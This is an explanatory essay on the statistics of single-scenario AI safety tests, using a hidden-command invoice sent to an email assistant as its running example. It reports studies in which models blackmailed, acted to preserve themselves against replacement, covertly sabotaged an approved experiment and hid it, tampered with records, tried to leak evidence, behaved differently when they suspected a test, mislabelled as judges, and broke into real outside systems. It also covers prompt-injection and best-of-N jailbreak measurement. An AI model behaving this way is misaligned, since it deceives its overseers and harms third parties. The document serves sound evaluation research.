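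*BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous biomedical requests, treats the scenario as the unit of comparison. It tests every model on the same 24 core scenarios and, for each pair of models, calculates the difference in the rate of harmful responses on each scenario. If neither model is worse overall, each difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The benchmark therefore flips the signs in every possible combination, or in a large random sample of them, and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. It then adjusts the results for making ten comparisons.

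With one scenario, this test can't detect a difference between models. Flipping the only sign leaves the gap the same size, so the P-value is always 1. With six scenarios, the smallest possible P-value is 2/64, or about 0.03, and it occurs only if the same model does worse in all six.

Covering more scenarios doesn't have to mean more attempts. If we again assume that the two models average 80% and 50% across emails, with the same standard deviation and correlation as before, Miller's formula requires 31 different emails and one attempt by each model at each email. That is slightly fewer than the 36 attempts the formula requires for the invoice alone, and the result would apply to emails in general. But the tester would have to write 30 more emails.

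### When several tries count as one

Two rates can also differ because the testers counted different things. In most jailbreak studies, the ASR is the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked, and "worked" can mean that at least one of many tries succeeded. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

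If an attack succeeds on 80% of single attempts against the old model and 50% against the new one, the new model is safer. But if the tester gives the attacker one try against the old model and three independent tries against the new one, the new model's rate will be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and it will look worse than the old model.

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published paper that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its new attack and 0.31 for an established one. For the new attack, the researchers collected 392 responses to every request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted the request as a success if that response passed. For the established attack, they collected one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the 58-point gap which attack is better.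 Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone on 160 requests from a large published comparison of 17 attack methods. That comparison had allowed each attack about 50 tries but had given the plain requests, its baseline, only one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each plain request from the same Llama 2 model at a very high temperature, the share of requests with at least one success was 0.83, compared with 0.88 for the best of the 17 attacks. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that much of the attacks' apparent advantage came from repeated tries.

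Changing the number of tries can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that rewrites requests with one that uses a fixed template, on 50 requests to a small open model. With up to 25 responses per request for the rewriting attack and one for the template, rewriting led by 64% to 32%. With at most five responses each, the template led by 66% to 16%. Gaps that large on 50 requests are unlikely to be sampling luck, although the researchers ran each version only once and did not test for significance. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the reversal isn't due to the number of responses alone. The effort was still unequal under the limit of five, because the rewriting attack uses extra model calls to revise its prompts and check the results.

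Both ways of counting are valid. The single-try rate applies to an attacker who can send only one email, and the many-try rate is closer for an attacker who can send a thousand. The number of tries also determines which differences are visible. Over 392 tries, success rates of 1% and 0.1% per try become 98% and 32% chances of at least one success, which are easy to tell apart, while rates of 80% and 50% both become practically 100%.

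A comparison with unequal numbers of attempts can still be informative if the model with the lower success rate was attacked more times. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time with a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. Extra attempts cannot lower the success rate, so the rate for Opus 5 after one attempt would have been 2.0% or less.

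### Why repeated tries work less often than the formula predicts

The formula holds for one scenario with a fixed $p$. Researchers often apply it to an average over many prompts, where it overstates the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks against the model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

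Suppose one of ten emails fools the assistant half the time and the other nine never do. The average success rate is 5% with one try, and it can never exceed 10%, however many tries are allowed. If all ten emails had a 5% chance on each try, the rate would reach 40% after ten tries and 99% after 100.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in jailbreak data covering 159 harmful requests. For each request, the probability that all $k$ tries failed fell exponentially with $k$, as the formula predicts. The average over requests fell much more slowly, roughly as $k^{-b}$. They proved that this happens when enough requests have success chances close to zero, and that the distribution of those chances near zero determines $b$. The exception was a small Llama model that attackers could eventually break on every request.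 It had no group of very resistant requests, and its average failure probability fell faster than a power law.

For Opus 4.5, the share of attacks that had not yet succeeded fell from 66% after ten attempts to 37% after 100. If the next tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor, it would be about 21% after 1,000 attempts.

A 2026 method makes this kind of forecast more systematically. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, try each request $n$ times and fit a Beta distribution to the success chances of the different requests. The success rate after a larger number of tries, $N$, is then approximately

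$$\text{ASR}_N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

When many requests have chances of success near zero, the Beta distribution's parameter $\alpha$ is small and the success rate rises slowly with more tries. From 100 tries at each of 159 requests, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 points over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The simpler approach, which puts each request's observed rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, was off by 12 points. It gives a request with no successes in 100 tries no chance of ever succeeding, even though a 0.5% chance per try would almost guarantee a success within 1,000.

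The method assumes that success chances follow a Beta distribution and that each request's tries are independent with a constant chance of success. The tries don't meet the second assumption if the attacker learns from each refusal. The Beta distribution may also not fit. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a similar distribution and got good results only after adding a parameter for the highest success chance in the set, which was often only 1% or 10%. Feng and colleagues checked the Beta distribution's fit to their own data and made accurate forecasts, but the fit applies only to the requests they used.

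The method can't work with the email test alone, because one scenario gives only one success chance, so there is no distribution to fit. The basic formula applies to repeated copies of the invoice, but it magnifies any uncertainty about $p$. After ten failed attempts, for example, the upper bound on $p$ is 26%, so the chance that at least one of the next 15 attempts succeeds could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

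### Tests that succeed on safe and unsafe models alike

People often take a high success rate as a sign of a good test. Kaur argues that it says little without a second number. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a test succeeds against an unsafe model and $q_0$ the probability that it succeeds against a safe one. If $n$ independent runs of the test all fail, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

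$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. If the test succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, a failure carries zero bits and leaves the odds unchanged, because it is equally likely with either kind. If the test succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, one failure carries 3.17 bits and cuts the odds ninefold. With rates of 90% and 85%, even five failures in a row carry only 2.92 bits. An ASR reports at most $q_1$, the success rate against unsafe models. That rate is 90% in all three tests, so an ASR can't distinguish them.

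The same applies to a successful attack, although Kaur's calculation covers only failures. A success multiplies the odds by $q_1/q_0$, which is 9 for the second test and only 1.06 for the third. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both reached 96%, so it couldn't have distinguished them even if one were much safer in other situations.

These rates are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring $q_1$ requires a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous ability or behaviour. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test succeeds against them. Estimating $q_0$ is even harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is safe.

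That agreement has to come from outside the test. If "unsafe" means "obeys this invoice", the invoice separates safe from unsafe models by definition, and Kaur's objection doesn't apply. The objection matters when someone uses the invoice as a sign of something broader, such as how the model handles hostile instructions in general. If every assistant on the market obeys the invoice, the test won't help the company choose between them, but it still shows that they all leak the payment list.

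### Comparisons that one scenario can support

Comparisons work best when the question is about the scenario itself. For the fall from eight successes in ten to none after the company added its filter, Fisher's test gives a P-value of 0.0007. To check whether the filter caused the fall, the tester should rerun the unfiltered version at the same time and with the same settings, and the annotator should label all the transcripts without knowing which version produced them. Blind labeling reduces the risk that the annotator is stricter with one version, but not the risk that they misread one version's style of response.

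The tester can compare two wordings of the hidden command in the same way, using one model. If both wordings get the same number of tries, this shows which one works better on that model in that invoice.

Two models that both resist the invoice ten times out of ten are much harder to compare, because their true rates could still differ by a lot.

One scenario can also refute a general claim about two models. Suppose a developer says its new model is at least as resistant as the old one to any hidden command. If a tester finds an email that the new model obeys in nine of ten attempts and the old one in three of ten, the P-value is 0.02, which is good evidence against the claim. If the tester tried many emails before finding that one, they should repeat the comparison with new attempts, as with the best of five invoices. If the gap remains, the claim is false, even if the new model is safer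 on every other email.

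## Where does small-sample reasoning fail for safety tests?

Most of the usual small-sample formulas assume that a scenario is a random draw from a known population and that the population average is what matters. Both assumptions are roughly true of an opinion poll. In a safety test, people usually pick scenarios because they work, as when a tester tries many emails and keeps the one that succeeds, which breaks the first assumption. The average also may not be what the reader needs.

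### Keeping the drafts that work

Suppose the tester writes 20 drafts of the hidden command, each of which really works 30% of the time, and tries every draft ten times. A particular draft succeeds six or more times with probability

$$P(S\ge 6)=\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k}=0.047,$$

and the probability that at least one of the 20 does so is

$$1-(1-0.047)^{20}=0.62.$$

The best draft gets 5.8 successes in ten attempts on average, so a tester who reports only that draft will probably report an attack success rate (ASR) of about 60%. The Wilson interval for six successes in ten attempts is 31% to 83%, which narrowly excludes the true rate of about 30%. Ten new attempts with that draft would produce about three successes.

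Real drafts differ, so the winner is usually partly better and partly lucky. The mix depends on the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the variation that lies between drafts. If the drafts' true rates follow a Beta distribution with mean $\mu$, a draft that succeeded $s$ times in $n$ attempts should succeed in fresh attempts at a rate of about

$$\frac{\mu\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right)+s}{\left(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\right)+n}.$$

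When a tester's drafts average a 30% success rate and one draft succeeds six times in ten, its expected rate on retesting is 40% if $\rho$ is 0.05 and 55% if $\rho$ is 1/3. A tester should therefore expect a larger drop when the drafts are small rewordings of one another than when they are very different.

Retesting the draft with fresh attempts removes the luck from its score, but the tester still chose this draft because the assistant is unusually weak against it. The retested 55% is a sound estimate of the draft's success rate, but it overstates the rate for hidden commands in general, which is 30% in this example.

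Lynch and colleagues describe doing this kind of search. They invent a situation in which an AI agent could do harm, simulate it with an automated auditor (an AI model that plays the user and the environment), and read the transcripts by hand. When they find a striking failure, they hold the scenario constant and run it 20 times on each of about a dozen models. In one scenario, a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that its managers have approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Only one of the other eleven models interfered covertly, and it did so in one run.

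They refined this scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that such "adverse selection" biases comparisons between models, since a low rate may only mean that nobody looked for a version that elicits the behaviour from that model. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs, but too few to rank models.

The bias works against the models used to develop a scenario. In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asks an agent on his laptop to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers developed it mostly against Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 tampered with the company's records in 2 of 20 runs, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. A search aimed at Opus 4.5 can't explain why DeepSeek did so much worse.

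A third scenario shows how much the number of leaks can depend on which draft researchers choose. In their main example transcript, Opus 4.5 finds apparently misleading safety claims, tries and fails to send confidential evidence outside the company, and coaches a nervous employee to raise the matter externally. In the version they used for counting, Opus 4.5 never leaked anything itself in 20 runs. Earlier drafts, in which the employee took a more active part, had produced more leaks.

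### No list to draw from

Drawing scenarios at random would solve the selection problem if there were something to draw from. A pollster can use a register of voters, but nobody has a register of the situations that an email assistant will meet. The average success rate over such situations would be

$$\mu=\sum_s w_s\,p_s,$$

where $p_s$ is the success rate in situation $s$ and $w_s$ is the share of real use that situation $s$ makes up. A tester can estimate $p_s$ by running the scenario, but has no way of learning $w_s$ from the test. Most people give every scenario the same weight without saying so. For Ministral 8B, which misbehaved in 18%, 98% and 16% of runs in the three companion scenarios, equal weights give an average of 44%. Other weights give anything from 16% to 98%. More runs wouldn't narrow this range, because the uncertainty is about which question the average answers.

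Attackers also change how common each scenario is in response to the results. If hidden commands in invoices work, criminals will send more of them, and if the company blocks invoices, they will move on to calendar invitations. Emails with hidden commands are therefore not a fixed population that a tester could sample given enough time.

One response is to give up on absolute rates and compare models in the same scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute did this in a contribution to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025). In situations where the model learned that it would be replaced, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. The Institute added that the absolute numbers do not indicate how often this would happen in normal use. Comparing models is sensible, but it doesn't fully solve the problem,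 because a ratio of two averages also depends on how the scenarios are weighted, and the order of two models can reverse from one scenario to the next.

Once people use a system, there is a real population of uses to sample from. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had its staff use early versions for programming, and an automated monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions. It found very few concerning actions, and no more than with earlier models. The ordinary formulas apply much better to this sample than to a staged scenario, though they don't account for the monitor's mistakes. But the population is software work at Anthropic, which is very unlikely to include a situation where an assistant discovers an executive's affair a few hours before that executive replaces it.

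### When the worst case matters

Suppose one assistant obeys any hidden command 10% of the time. Another always obeys the commands in one email out of ten and never obeys the rest. Both have an average rate of 10%. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the second assistant will find the email that always works and send only that one. Against such attackers, the company needs to know

$$p_{\max}=\max_s\,p_s,$$

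the success rate in the worst situation.

A single scenario provides better evidence about the worst-case rate, $p_{\max}$, than about the average. The worst-case rate must be at least as high as the rate in the invoice scenario, even though the tester went looking for a weak spot. If the eight successes in ten came after the tester had settled on the invoice, the lower end of the Wilson interval applies to the worst case too, so $p_{\max}$ is probably at least 49%. Searching for weak spots biases an estimate of the average, but it is a better way to look for the maximum than random sampling, because ten randomly chosen emails have less than a 10% chance of including one of the worst 1%. However, a scenario in which the attack fails puts no upper limit on the worst case.

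An average can also obscure rare but serious harm. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It found three cases in which Claude had broken into a real outside system. That is a rate of about 0.002%, but each case had a real victim. A few weeks later, a fourth case turned up in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed.

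With enough freedom to invent situations, a tester could probably make almost any model misbehave, and every model would then have a worst-case rate near 100%. The company therefore has to decide which situations are plausible enough to count. This is a milder form of the population problem, because the company needs to know only which situations could occur, not how often. For each scenario, Lynch and colleagues ask whether something like it could arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way outside the test.

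### From 96% to zero

Repeating a test is useful only if the thing being tested stays the same. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs of Anthropic's scenario. In 2026, Anthropic reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anyone on the test. The slightly older Sonnet 4.5 came close to that result, acting deceptively twice on an expanded set of about 52,000 prompts.

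The prompts were variations on a few staged situations, so they provide far less evidence than 52,000 independent attempts would. The count also doesn't show why the rate fell, and there are four possible explanations.

Anthropic concluded that the blackmail came mostly from a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and had no examples of a model acting through tools such as an email account. In a situation the training hadn't covered, the model seems to have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way science fiction often does. To test remedies, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three staged dilemmas, including the blackmail scenario.

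| Extra training data | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that resist the temptation | 15% |
| The same, with responses that also reason about ethics | 3% |
| About three times as much of the improved data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma themselves | about 1% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for this explanation. Its data looks little like the test, because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. It also took only about 1/28 as much text as the row above, and the resulting model did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

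Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas closely resembling the blackmail scenario. Anthropic calls such training risky, and Sonnet 4.5's record in less familiar situations shows why. So a blackmail rate of zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere for these two models than it is for Opus 4.5 or later models.

Anthropic published the code for the scenario, and newspapers reported the story widely, so models pretrained since then may have seen it in their training text. This can't explain the results in the table, because Anthropic pretrained those models before it published the study. A tester could check for this in newer models by rewriting the scenario with a different company, secret and threat. If a model behaves well in the original and badly in the rewritten version, familiarity with the original is a likely reason.

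A model may behave well in a test because it can tell that researchers are watching. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 remarked unprompted that it might be in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. When the Institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models, so it seems to have become more willing to mention the possibility.

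Anthropic also found that, during training, Sonnet 4.5's internal signals linked to fake or fictional content grew stronger when it read the staged dilemmas. Suppressing the signals linked to recognising tests made misbehaviour more common in some cases. Even in the worst case, Sonnet 4.5 behaved no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explains only part of the improvement.

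A later experiment reported by Lynch and colleagues allows a rough estimate for the blackmail scenario itself. Suppressing the same kind of signal raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had blackmailed in 79% of runs in the original study. If recognition had caused the whole fall, suppressing it should have brought the rate back to near 79%, but the rate recovered less than a tenth of that. This estimate depends on how well the suppression worked, which may have been incomplete or may have disturbed the model in other ways.

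The four explanations are also connected. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5 remarks on tests more often because its safety training included more situations like those in the tests. Training on near copies of a test can thus teach a model both to behave well and to recognise when it is being tested.

I would put most weight on training, at least for the fall in this scenario, because the experiments show that training alone can produce such a fall and the rebound under suppression was small. It is much less clear how a later model would act in a similar real situation. In the Haiku 4.5 system card, quoted by the blogger Willison, Anthropic declined to report full results for the blackmail scenario and two others because the model had often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic wrote that it did not trust the suite "to be representative of behavior in the real extreme situations". It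 later described Haiku 4.5 as the first model with a perfect score. The score may well be accurate, but by Anthropic's earlier reasoning it is weak evidence about real blackmail.

A tester also can't correct for test recognition with a fixed discount, because it doesn't affect all models alike. In the original study, Anthropic told Claude to decide whether it was in a test before acting, and Claude misbehaved more when it concluded that the situation was real. But Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment most often and also suspected a test most often. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs where it voiced the suspicion and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested much more often than earlier models, but that these remarks had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. Discarding transcripts with such remarks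 doesn't solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

An automated judge's error rate can also depend on its circumstances. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that developers would use "no" labels to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time. When the prompt said that they would train against "yes" labels instead, it was wrong 3% of the time. Judges from other companies were much less affected, though the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. Any correction for labelling errors assumes that the judge errs at the same rate in the real test as in the trial that measured its errors,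 but here one sentence about the purpose of the labels changed that rate.

### Are single-scenario demonstrations worth publishing?

Some researchers think AI safety research relies too heavily on staged demonstrations. Summerfield and colleagues compare recent work on deceptive AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and such stories convinced many people that apes could form sentences. The ape researchers wrote down the most impressive signs without asking how often chance would produce them. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unwittingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's most famous long "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange.

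Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in AI research. In the well-known story of GPT-4 hiring a human worker online and lying to them to pass a test meant to keep out bots, a researcher had suggested the hiring site and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. In a study of cheating at chess, the definition of a "hack" included making an unexpected move, which might just be a bad one. They also object to the contrived set-up of the blackmail study, which left the model no other option.

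Their main remedy is a control condition, a version of the test that differs only in the suspected cause. For the email assistant, this could be the same invoice without the hidden command. If the assistant never forwards the payment list in that version, the command causes the forwarding. This requires ten more attempts but no new scenario.

Defenders of these studies say they are searches for failures, which don't need a representative sample any more than a crash investigator needs a random selection of flights. Anthropic described the blackmail study as red teaming and explained that it had left the model only one way out, a harmful one, to make misbehaviour easier to count and to compare between models. Defenders can add that the result matters even if the setting is unrealistic, because developers train models not to blackmail people in any setting, and the result shows that the training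 failed.

Some of the criticism fits the blackmail study badly. It had a control condition, with no threat to the model and no conflict over its goals, and no model misbehaved there. It was also more than an anecdote, with 100 runs for each of 16 models. Summerfield and colleagues compare a single incident to a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. A hundred runs settle that question for the scenario. They don't settle how the player behaves in other matches, and here the critics are right. (They also acknowledge that their criticisms don't apply to every study.)

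The defenders' best evidence is that the scenario led Anthropic to the gap in its safety training, and closing that gap improved behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the original. The scenario was very useful for finding a fault, even though it was contrived and its average rate was meaningless.

Defenders of small-sample reasoning go wrong mostly in how they present results. The blackmail study put its results in a bar chart of "blackmail rates", which readers can easily mistake for traits of the models, and claimed that the behaviour "generalizes across many frontier models". The behaviour did recur across models, but only within a few scenarios that the researchers had built to produce it.

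The critics also reject the argument that the danger is grave enough to justify weaker evidence, because it could lead researchers to see what they fear. I think they are right about what researchers should claim, but that weaker evidence can still justify a precaution. For example, a company can reasonably take its email assistant offline after one unexplained leak, even though one leak isn't strong evidence of a high rate.

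The two sides have since moved closer. The UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues worked on their critique, has published scenario tests and says it is revising them in line with the critique's suggestions. One of its researchers also co-authored the 2026 follow-up by Lynch and colleagues, who published their transcripts, gave an interval for each rate and warned readers not to rank the models. They propose a fixed, shared set of scenarios that favours no developer, which would remove the bias that comes from searching against particular models. But a fixed public set would become less useful over time because newer models can be trained on it, so its maintainers would have to keep writing new scenarios or withhold some.

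## How should such a rate be reported, and what should be added first?

A tester who has only the invoice result can still publish something useful if readers can see how small the test was. Medical researchers often publish small studies, and they have separate reporting checklists for pilot trials, single-patient trials and case reports.

### What doctors state about small studies

A pilot trial is a small trial done to find out whether a larger one can go ahead, and how. In *Consort 2010 statement*, the CONSORT extension for pilot trials, Sandra Eldridge and colleagues (2016) advise against using a pilot to test whether a treatment works, because it usually has too few patients for that. They say authors should put "pilot" or "feasibility" in the title, explain why they chose that number of participants, give the denominator for every result, and report an interval or another measure of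 uncertainty with every estimate.

Researchers may change a pilot's methods along the way, but they should report each change and the reason for it. Eldridge and colleagues describe a trial that planned to sort patients' lifestyle changes into four categories. The researchers couldn't tell "persisted" from "maintained" in the interviews, so they merged the two and reported the change. A red teamer who decides halfway through the transcripts to count drafts as successes has made a similar change and should report it too.

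Calling a study a pilot doesn't justify its small size. According to *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials*, some studies are called pilots only because they were small or took place in one centre, with no clear plan for a main trial. Safety researchers can misuse the word "preliminary" in the same way.

CENT is the CONSORT extension for trials on one patient. As *N-of-1 trials* summarises it, researchers should state how many treatment periods they planned, how long each lasted, how they drew the order of treatments, and how they handled effects that carry over from one period to the next. They should also explain any departure from the plan. The result still applies only to that patient. In the email test, an assistant that keeps notes between sessions would have a similar carry-over effect, because its second attempt would not start fresh.

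The CARE guideline, a 13-item checklist from 2013, covers case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to one patient. These reports give a timeline, the tests, the other diagnoses considered, the treatment, the follow-up, and the reasons for any claim about cause and effect. A case report has no denominator, so it can show that a drug reaction happened but not how often it happens. A single red-teaming transcript has the same limit. A red teamer who reports one could also list other explanations for the result, such as that the assistant forwards payment lists to anyone who asks, with or without a hidden command.

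These checklists improve the report but not the study, so a tester could follow every item and still have tested only one scenario. *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*, a similar checklist for psychology, sets a minimum for reporting and leaves advice on design and analysis to textbooks.

### Six things to state

Most of what these checklists require also applies to a single-scenario attack success rate (ASR). Suppose the tester in the email test used the first draft of the invoice and discarded nothing.

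| What to state | In the email test |
|---|---|
| Successes and attempts | 8 of 10, with no attempts left out |
| Where the scenario came from | The tester wrote it, used the first draft and discarded none |
| The success rule, and when the tester fixed it | Sending the payment list or drafting the email to send it; settled while reading the transcripts |
| Who labelled, and what they knew | The tester, who wrote the attack and hoped to see it work |
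| The system | Model version, date, instructions, tools, filters, temperature, seeds, one run |
| The interval and what it covers | 49% to 94% (Wilson), for this invoice, this version and this annotator |

The attack success rate depends on whether the denominator includes attempts that broke down. If a tester started twelve attempts, of which eight succeeded and two ended in a server error, the success rate is 80% among completed attempts but 67% among all attempts. Either figure is acceptable if the report explains why two attempts were not completed.

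For the success rule, Wan and colleagues suggest judging whether the model did what the attacker asked separately from whether the output could cause harm, since testers tend to merge the two questions. The tester and the colleague disagree about this distinction. An assistant that drafts the forbidden email and asks for permission has gone along with the command, but nothing has leaked unless the user agrees. Wan and colleagues also recommend reporting the annotator's relevant expertise and the prompt, version and cut-off of any automated judge.

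A short report can put the ten transcripts and their labels in an appendix. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published definitions of attack success rate are often ambiguous and that the code released with a paper often omits the calculation. They say such problems are usually impossible to correct without detailed records. With the transcripts, the colleague can recount the successes under the stricter rule in a few minutes.

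### What the guidance for AI tests leaves out

General guidance on testing AI models covers several of these items, but for much larger tests. In January 2026, NIST released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers only automated benchmarks, and guidelines for other kinds of tests should follow.

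Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reviews each practice in the draft. Under the draft, evaluators document their settings, analyse the uncertainty, share their data, and qualify their claims. The draft also treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It names the model's sampling and the choice of test questions as sources of random variation. With a single scenario, the tester can measure only the variation from sampling. The draft doesn't include the annotator as a source, and in the email test the same person wrote the attack and judged it.

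The Princeton researchers, who tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, want NIST to go further. They run every task five times and vary the wording of the instructions. In their tests, AI agents often coped with a failing server but went wrong when someone merely rephrased the request.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, builds on the NIST draft. It excludes red-team testing, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, and the interpretation of results, but one of its rules fits the email test well. Evaluators should keep the questions they use to adjust a test separate from those behind the reported result, and record the settings they tried and discarded. It calls failing to separate them one of the most common and consequential mistakes in testing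 what a model can do. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploring, 70% to 80% for adjusting and 20% to 30% for the final result. A tester can't split one invoice this way, but can stop editing it and then run new attempts.

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the number of clusters next to each score, with the standard error in parentheses. For the email test, this would be "10 attempts, 1 scenario, 80% (13)". The scenario count is probably the most useful entry, and few published rates include it.

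The rest of Miller's advice assumes many questions drawn from a larger population, and one of the formulas goes badly wrong without them. To allow for clustering, Miller adds a term to the ordinary standard error:

$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(Y_{i,c}-\text{ASR})(Y_{j,c}-\text{ASR}).$$

Here $Y_{i,c}$ is the label of attempt $i$ in cluster $c$. If attempts in the same cluster tend to come out alike, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the adjustment tripled it. With only one cluster, however, the deviations from the mean add up to zero, so the sum of the products is always negative. For eight successes in ten it is −1.6, which gives

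$$\text{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1.6}{90}-\frac{1.6}{100} = 0.0018.$$

The standard error falls from 13 points to 4. A tester who applied the formula without noticing the problem would report a rate of 80%, plus or minus 8 points, for hidden commands in general. The correct entry for that interval is "not estimable from this test", unless the tester takes an estimate of the variation between scenarios from another study.

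### Rewriting the claim

Someone summarising the email test would probably write "the attack succeeds 80% of the time". The ten attempts support this sentence instead:

> In ten attempts with one test invoice, this version of the assistant obeyed the hidden command eight times, as judged by the person who wrote the invoice, or six times if only sent emails count.

The past tense matters because "succeeds" is a forecast. "One test invoice" replaces "the attack", which readers will take to mean every kind of hidden command. The counts replace the percentage because 80% could also come from 800 successes in 1,000 attempts. A second sentence can add that the interval of 49% to 94% applies to this invoice and the more lenient count, and that nobody tested other emails.

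A headline has less room, but "Assistant obeyed command hidden in test invoice in 8 of 10 attempts" is still short and accurate.

### What to add first

The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. For a tester with one scenario, this order makes sense:

| Addition | New attempts | What it can reveal |
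|---|---|---|
| A second annotator for the existing transcripts | 0 | Whether someone else would count the same successes |
| Fresh attempts after the tester stops editing the scenario | 10 | Whether the first result was partly lucky |
| Five rewordings of the command, two attempts each | 10 | Whether the attack depends on its exact wording |
| Five emails by another author, two attempts each | 10 | Whether it works outside the tester's own idea of an attack |
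| More attempts at the same invoice | 90 | A more exact rate for this invoice |

The first four rows together need 30 new attempts, a third of what the last row needs.

A second annotator should be added first, because every later result depends on the labels and a vague labeling rule is easiest to repair before there are more transcripts to relabel. With one scenario, though, a second annotator hardly reduces the error in the planning table. If two people would disagree about one transcript in five, ten transcripts have an 89% chance of showing at least one disagreement. If they would disagree about one in twenty, the chance is only 40%, so complete agreement on ten transcripts doesn't prove much.

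The second annotator should not see the original labels or know what the tester hopes to find. The tester can arrange this by mixing in transcripts from a version of the invoice without the hidden command and showing the annotator only what the assistant did. This takes a few more attempts but also provides a control condition. In a larger test, the second annotator needs to label only a subset of the transcripts, as long as it includes some that the first annotator labelled failures.

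Once the tester has stopped changing the invoice, ten fresh attempts take a few minutes to run. They matter most if the tester discarded drafts, and the tester should then report the new rate on its own. If the invoice was the first draft, the tester can combine the two sets of ten.

The new rate will differ somewhat from the old one even if nothing is wrong. If the first ten attempts were a fair sample and every true rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the next ten would produce four or fewer successes only about 6% of the time. A result that low would suggest that luck or some unnoticed change affected the first result.

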